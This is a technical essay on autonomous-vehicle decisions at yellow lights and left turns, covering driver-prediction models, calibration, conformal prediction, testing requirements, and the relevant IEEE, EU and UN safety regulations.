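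Drivers behind might also learn to expect caution. Waymo's cars are easy to recognise, and a driver who knows that they always stop when they can may leave more room. That would require every version of the software to behave consistently, and it wouldn't help a driver encountering one of the cars for the first time.

The two policies conflict mainly where stopping and going are both safe and lawful. If the vehicle can't reach the line before red, it shouldn't go just because some people would. But if it can clear the intersection before cross traffic gets a green, stopping gives that traffic little extra protection and may put the driver behind at risk. The case for human-like timing is stronger there, unless there is another reason for caution, such as the queues that hid Uber's car in Tempe.

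### Making a stop easier to follow

Li, Sifakis and colleagues describe a cautious approach in which the vehicle slows as it approaches a green light, in case the light changes. If both vehicles in the 50 km/h example had already slowed to 40 km/h, with the same 12 m gap, the autonomous vehicle could stop within 35 m by braking at 2.0 m/s². A follower who took two seconds to respond would need to brake at 2.9 m/s² instead of 6.5 m/s². However, this approach delays the vehicle at every green light, and slowing for a green can surprise people.

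An autonomous vehicle that uses all the room up to the stop line gives the driver behind more distance to brake. If the vehicle in the example stopped 3 m short of the line, the slow follower would have to brake at 8.2 m/s² rather than 6.5. Waymo (2016) described a collision involving a test car whose human driver had braked for a pedestrian. The company calculated that its software would have braked slightly less hard and stopped a little closer to the crosswalk, which would have left more margin for the car behind but might not have prevented the collision.

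**Watching the gap behind.** A vehicle with rear-facing sensors could estimate how hard the driver behind would have to brake, and go through the yellow if that was too hard and going was safe and lawful. It should never run a red light because of a tailgater. In the example, this rule would send the vehicle through. In Tennessee it would have to stop, because a car there must be clear of the intersection before red, and the vehicle would still be crossing when the 4-second yellow ended. In the nine states that allow entry only when stopping is impossible or unsafe, a close follower might count as a reason to go, but a developer would want legal advice first.

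Autoware can anticipate a yellow by using the remaining time that a connected signal broadcasts. Suppose a vehicle at 50 km/h will be 70 m from the line when a 4-second yellow begins, so it can't get through before red. If it waits for the yellow, it must brake at about 1.5 m/s² to stop at the line, but with three seconds' notice it needs only 0.9 m/s². The driver behind then sees the vehicle slow down while the light is still green, without knowing why, but has more time and distance to respond.

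## How far safety can rest on a predicted decision

If an autonomous vehicle could rely on a prediction that an oncoming driver will stop, it could turn left before the other car had visibly slowed. The argument for letting it do so has four premises:

1. The model predicts drivers' decisions accurately.
2. It stays accurate on the roads where the vehicle drives.
3. Its probabilities are right, so that among drivers with a predicted 1 percent chance of going, about one in a hundred goes.
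4. When a prediction is wrong, the vehicle can still avoid a crash.

VISTA-DZ did well in its main test, with 13 errors in 193 predictions. But a turning vehicle acts only when the model predicts "stop", so the dangerous error is predicting "stop" for a driver who then goes. A developer could have the vehicle act only on near-certain predictions and wait otherwise, which might bring its error rate far below the model's overall 7 percent. This would work only if the model's probabilities are accurate.

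Accuracy is less certain on other roads. In one experiment, VISTA-DZ's accuracy fell from 90 percent in the simulator to 71 percent in a real car, and drivers also change their behaviour when signals change. Khoshkdahan and colleagues note that most of their drivers held German licences and that stopping habits may differ elsewhere. The usual remedy is to collect local data. Wei and colleagues recommend training the model on simulated approaches, then adjusting it with a limited number of real ones. Local data can correct for differences that exist when developers collect it, but not for later changes, such as a detour that brings hurried commuters to a quiet intersection.

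### Checking the probabilities

The third premise is that the model is calibrated. To check this, researchers group the predictions by probability and count how many drivers in each group went. An invented test of 1,000 drivers might look like this:

| Predicted chance of going | Drivers | Expected to go | Went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 15 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 26 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 44 |
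| 90% | 200 | 180 | 172 |

This model puts the four groups in the right order, and the total number of drivers who went, 257, is close to the predicted 255. But in the 1 percent group, the only one where a turning vehicle might act, 15 out of 500 drivers went, three times the predicted 5. The developer could relabel that group "3 percent", which is a simple form of recalibration. That figure would still be imprecise, because 15 out of 500 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1.7 to 4.9 percent.

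Common training methods, such as giving extra weight to "go" decisions as the Karlsruhe researchers did, can distort the predicted probabilities. If they chose the weights so that stops and goes counted equally, as developers often do, a predicted 50 percent chance of going would correspond to a real chance of about 30 percent. Overstating the chance of going makes an autonomous vehicle more careful when turning in front of the driver, but less careful when following the driver, because it underestimates the chance that the driver ahead will brake.

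VISTA-DZ has a different distortion. Wei and colleagues trained it with focal loss, which multiplies the penalty for each case by the square of the probability the model gave to the wrong answer, so easy cases count for very little. A network that minimised this loss perfectly would predict a 69 percent chance of going where the true chance was 90 percent, and 85 percent where it was 99. These predictions stay on the same side of 50 percent as the true chances, so the distortion doesn't affect the accuracy figure. Real networks often err in the other direction, becoming overconfident when they fit their training data too closely. Only a comparison with observed frequencies would show which effect is larger, and neither study reports one.

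### Uncertainty that more data can't remove

A model may predict a 60 percent chance that a driver will go because its training data included too few similar cases, or because it included plenty and the driver went in 60 percent of them.

If 6 of 10 recorded drivers went through the yellow from a certain speed and distance, the true share could be from 26 to 88 percent. If 600 of 1,000 went, the range narrows to between 57 and 63 percent. The extra data removes almost all the doubt about the share, but the next driver still has about a 40 percent chance of stopping. Training several networks on different samples of the data can help show whether a prediction is uncertain because data is scarce or because drivers vary. If the networks' predictions differ widely, the model needs more examples. If they are all about 60 percent, the drivers are probably divided.

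The remaining uncertainty depends on what the model can observe. A sensor that detected brake lights, or a profile that recorded a driver's habits, would explain part of the split between stopping and going. But some drivers haven't yet decided when the light turns yellow, so no measurement at that moment can reveal their decision. Driver 19, whose decisions VISTA-DZ predicted with only 66 percent accuracy, may have been one of them.

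A model that reliably predicts whether a driver will stop can still be imprecise about when the driver will decide. VISTA-DZ correctly predicted 95 percent of driver 7's decisions to stop or go, but its typical error (root mean square) in predicting when that driver would decide was 0.64 seconds, compared with 0.46 seconds across all 20 drivers. A car at 60 km/h travels nearly 11 m in 0.64 seconds. A vehicle waiting to see whether this driver brakes might therefore have to wait longer than usual.

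### Predicting a set of outcomes

A model can output a set of outcomes that will include the true one at a guaranteed rate, instead of a single answer. The best-known method is conformal prediction. At a yellow light the set is "stop", "go" or both, and "both" means the model's prediction is too uncertain to choose between them.

An analyst can build a prediction set using, say, 99 recorded decisions that the model didn't train on. The analyst takes the probability that the model gave to what each driver actually did and sorts these from highest to lowest. If the 95th is 20 percent, the set for a new driver includes every decision with a predicted probability of at least 20 percent. A prediction of 90 percent "go" and 10 percent "stop" gives a set containing only "go", while 60 and 40 percent gives both.

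If the new driver resembles the recorded ones, the new case is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the first 95, and if it is, the set includes what the driver does. This holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, though a poor model gives "both" more often.

However, the guarantee is an average over all drivers. If four fifths of the cases are easy and the prediction sets are right for 99 percent of them, the sets can be right for only 79 percent of the hard cases and still reach 95 percent overall. Higher guarantees also need more data. With fewer than 9,999 recorded decisions, the method can meet a 99.99 percent guarantee only by predicting "both" every time.

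It also fails when conditions change. Suppose a tenth of the drivers at the original intersection are in a hurry, and the sets miss the decisions of 32 percent of them and 2 percent of everyone else, which averages to the permitted 5 percent. At an intersection beside a railway station, where half the drivers are in a hurry, the same sets would miss 17 percent. If hurry doesn't show in the car's speed or position, no one could detect the problem from the model's output.

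Developers can respond by tracking misses and widening the prediction sets when there are too many. That works well for a 95 percent guarantee, where misses are frequent enough to estimate their rate. If the guarantee allows only one miss in 10,000 predictions, a vehicle's miss rate could be ten times the limit for a long time before the records showed it.

### How certain a vehicle has to be

Let *p* be the probability that going now leads to a conflict with another car, *C* the cost of a crash and *W* the cost of waiting. If every conflict ends in a crash, going has an expected cost of *p* × *C*. The vehicle should go only if:

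*p* × *C* < *W*, or *p* < *W* / *C*

If a crash is 10,000 times as bad as waiting, an autonomous vehicle should proceed only when the predicted probability that the other driver will stop is above 99.99 percent.

A ratio of 10,000 to 1 between the cost of a crash and the cost of a wait is low. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, a five-second wait costs about 3 cents. A crash would then cost less than $300, which might not cover a new bumper. North Carolina puts the cost of a fatal or disabling crash at $3.29 million, more than 100 million times the cost of the wait.

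Two things make the requirement less strict. First, waiting can also be dangerous, for example if it leaves the vehicle in the intersection when the cross street gets a green light, and *W* should include that risk. Second, many conflicts don't become crashes because someone brakes in time. If only one conflict in 100 becomes a crash, the acceptable probability of a conflict rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. A developer would need evidence for the one-in-100 figure as well as for the prediction.

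Under this rule, the autonomous vehicle in the earlier left-turn case should wait for evidence that the second oncoming car, which was 100 m from its stop line when the light turned yellow, is braking. Even if the predicted 99 percent probability that the car will stop is correct, the expected loss from turning would be 100 times that from waiting.

Seeing the car brake may not be enough either, because some drivers brake and then go. Suppose that by a certain point every driver who will stop has started braking, and so has one in 20 of those who will go. Seeing the car brake by that point would reduce the chance of the driver going from 1 percent to about 0.05 percent. That is still five times the limit, and more precise radar would not lower it. The vehicle has to keep tracking the car until the braking has lasted long enough to rule out most changes of mind.

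### How much testing that would take

If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate *r* that the result leaves plausible, at 95 percent confidence, satisfies:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 193 trials, *r* is just over 1.5 percent, so even a perfect score on a test the size of VISTA-DZ's would be consistent with an error rate more than 150 times the 0.0001 limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.0001 takes about 30,000 trials with no errors, or about 47,000 with one error. VISTA-DZ made 13 errors in its 193 trials, so its overall error rate could be as high as 10 percent. Its error rate on near-certain predictions might be much lower, but there were fewer of those to test.

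The trials also have to be independent, which repeated approaches by the same people aren't. If one driver in 100 habitually brakes at yellow and then goes, a group of 20 drivers has an 82 percent chance of including none of them, no matter how many times each of the 20 is recorded.

A company with a fleet can answer part of this objection. Its vehicles could record predictions about other drivers without acting on them, then check each one against what the driver did. A thousand vehicles that each recorded three decisions a day would collect 30,000 in ten days, from nearly as many drivers. But the measured accuracy would be an average over many intersections, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

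A simulator can make rare events happen more often. Suppose one oncoming driver in 10,000 runs the red while a vehicle is turning. The simulator can raise that to one in ten and count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash, so the estimated crash rate stays correct on average. This method is called importance sampling. Liu and colleagues used it in Michigan to estimate Autoware's crash rate. To check their simulated traffic, they compared its human drivers' crash rate, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate of 3.00 per million miles in five years of Michigan crash data.

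That agreement supports the total but is weak evidence about any one behaviour. If real drivers ran the red three times as often as the simulated ones, the estimated risk of a crash with a red-light runner would be about a third of the true risk. Ranjan and colleagues found in Gainesville that the rate at which simulated drivers run the red can be badly wrong. Importance sampling greatly reduces the number of trials, but someone still has to measure how often real drivers take the dangerous action.

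### When the prediction is wrong

A wrong prediction does no harm if the vehicle can still change its plan. Suppose a vehicle starts its left turn 3 m short of the oncoming lane and accelerates at 2 m/s². If it takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop before the lane as long as it starts to respond within the first 1.3 seconds. After that, it cannot avoid entering the lane.

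In the example with the second oncoming car, the vehicle would start 3.3 seconds after the onset of yellow and could still stop until 4.6 seconds. By then, the oncoming car's motion would show clearly whether its driver was braking for the light. A prediction of "stop" could justify rolling forward, as long as the vehicle enters the lane only after the other car has braked. If the prediction is wrong, the vehicle stops again and its passengers feel a jolt, but a driver following it into the turn may not expect the stop.

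Developers sometimes estimate how often two safeguards will both fail by multiplying their failure rates. If the prediction is wrong once in 100 turns and the check for braking fails once in 100, the estimate is once in 10,000. This is valid only if the failures are independent. If a fifth of the wrong predictions happen because a truck hides the oncoming car, and the truck also makes the check for braking fail, both safeguards fail at least once in 500 turns.

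### Three ways to plan

Suppose a vehicle is waiting to turn left, and a well-calibrated model gives the oncoming driver a 97 percent chance of stopping. The vehicle's decision depends on which outcomes its planner considers:

| The planner considers | Decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the likeliest outcome | Turn | The driver goes 3 times in 100 |
| Each outcome, weighted by probability and cost | Wait, since going costs 300 times as much | Relies on very small probabilities being right |
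| Every physically possible move | Wait until no car could reach the conflict point in time | May never turn |

An autonomous vehicle that guarded against every physically possible move would not need prediction, but it could never turn while a car was waiting at the opposite stop line, even one facing a red light. If that car were 10 m from where the paths cross, its driver could accelerate at 3 m/s² and get there in 2.6 seconds, while the turn takes 4 seconds.

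Pedestrians would have the same effect. Someone standing a metre from the vehicle's path can step into it in about half a second. A vehicle that responds in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop within that time only if it is travelling at about 6 km/h or less, so it would have to pass anyone standing at the kerb at walking pace. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation from the engineering society's project on safe driving models, includes a similar question: would a human driver expect a pedestrian to jump sideways into the road at any moment, or rely on experience of what is reasonably foreseeable?

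The project planned around bounded assumptions about what other drivers will do. At a yellow light, a developer might assume that any approaching driver could keep going for some time after the light turns red, but that a driver who has stopped for a red will stay stopped. The second assumption will occasionally be false, but a turning vehicle can't function without it.

Such a plan can limit the harm from wrong predictions by letting the vehicle go only if the fixed assumptions allow it and the model also predicts little risk. If the model wrongly predicts that the other driver will go, the vehicle waits needlessly. If it wrongly predicts that the driver will stop, the vehicle still enters only when the fixed assumptions allow it. In the alternative design, where a confident "stop" prediction overrides the fixed assumptions, every such error can put the vehicle in another car's path.

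The extra caution has to be harmless, though. Waiting a second longer at the line is usually harmless, but braking in moving traffic because of a false alarm can cause a rear-end crash.

If a vehicle never lets a prediction override its fixed assumptions, and those assumptions are too strict, it will sometimes hold up traffic when a good model could have shown that the way was clear. This is a serious objection, but the developer can address it by loosening the assumptions themselves, using evidence from many drivers, and testing the change before release. That is safer than letting the model make an exception for one driver based on a second or two of motion.

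### What standards and regulators require

The standard that came out of the project, IEEE's *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), defines a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. It expressly excludes errors of prediction and perception and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer who follows it still has no standard for how often a stop-or-go model may be wrong. IEEE's companion guide (2024) covers how to choose values for the assumptions in a given situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate them by analysing how the safety model then behaves. IEEE has since approved a 2025 amendment to the standard.

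In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher overall risk, for passengers and other road users, than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must document that its system is free of such risk, including hazards from missed detections and from other people's reasonably foreseeable errors, which surely include running a red light. Because the definition covers overall risk, a vehicle with a mediocre predictor could pass if its other safeguards made up for it, and an excellent predictor would not guarantee a pass.

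The same law comes close to worst-case planning in one setting, automated valet parking. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires these systems to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in the vehicle's path ahead. The speed limit of 30 km/h makes this more realistic. A vehicle with the reactions and brakes in the pedestrian example needs 16 m to stop from 50 km/h, but just under 7 m from 30 km/h. It would still have to go slower wherever someone could step out closer than that.

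A UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of a global technical regulation and a separate UN Regulation, which is not yet in force. The UN sent the draft of the UN Regulation to the participating countries on July 30, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026).

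At a meeting in March, the Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, monitoring in service and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe. The *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, covers how to interpret these requirements for automated driving systems (ADS). It was published with reports of the meetings. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the proposal for the global regulation, also calls for validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.

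The draft UN regulation also addresses excessive caution by restricting unreasonable disruption to traffic. A British proposal in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns are not unreasonable disruption, even if other drivers have to adjust their speed. This would clearly cover a vehicle that waits to see an oncoming car brake before turning, but probably not one that could never turn while a car was stopped opposite it.

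In the United States, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on the draft global regulation, including on how it might relate to future domestic rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory national standard on July 30, 2026, that applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Liu and colleagues consider several international standards inadequate for driverless vehicles, including ISO 21448, which covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough, and UL 4600, which covers safety cases. They object that these standards focus on the vehicle's own systems instead of its behavior in traffic, and that they rely on predetermined scenarios even though deep-learning software can respond differently from one run to the next. They want estimates of crash rates instead. The UN approach allows a manufacturer to include such estimates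 in its safety case. If its vehicles turned left because they predicted that an oncoming driver would stop, the manufacturer would have to justify the error rate of those predictions in the safety case. It could check that rate in service by recording every oncoming driver who went after the model had predicted a stop.
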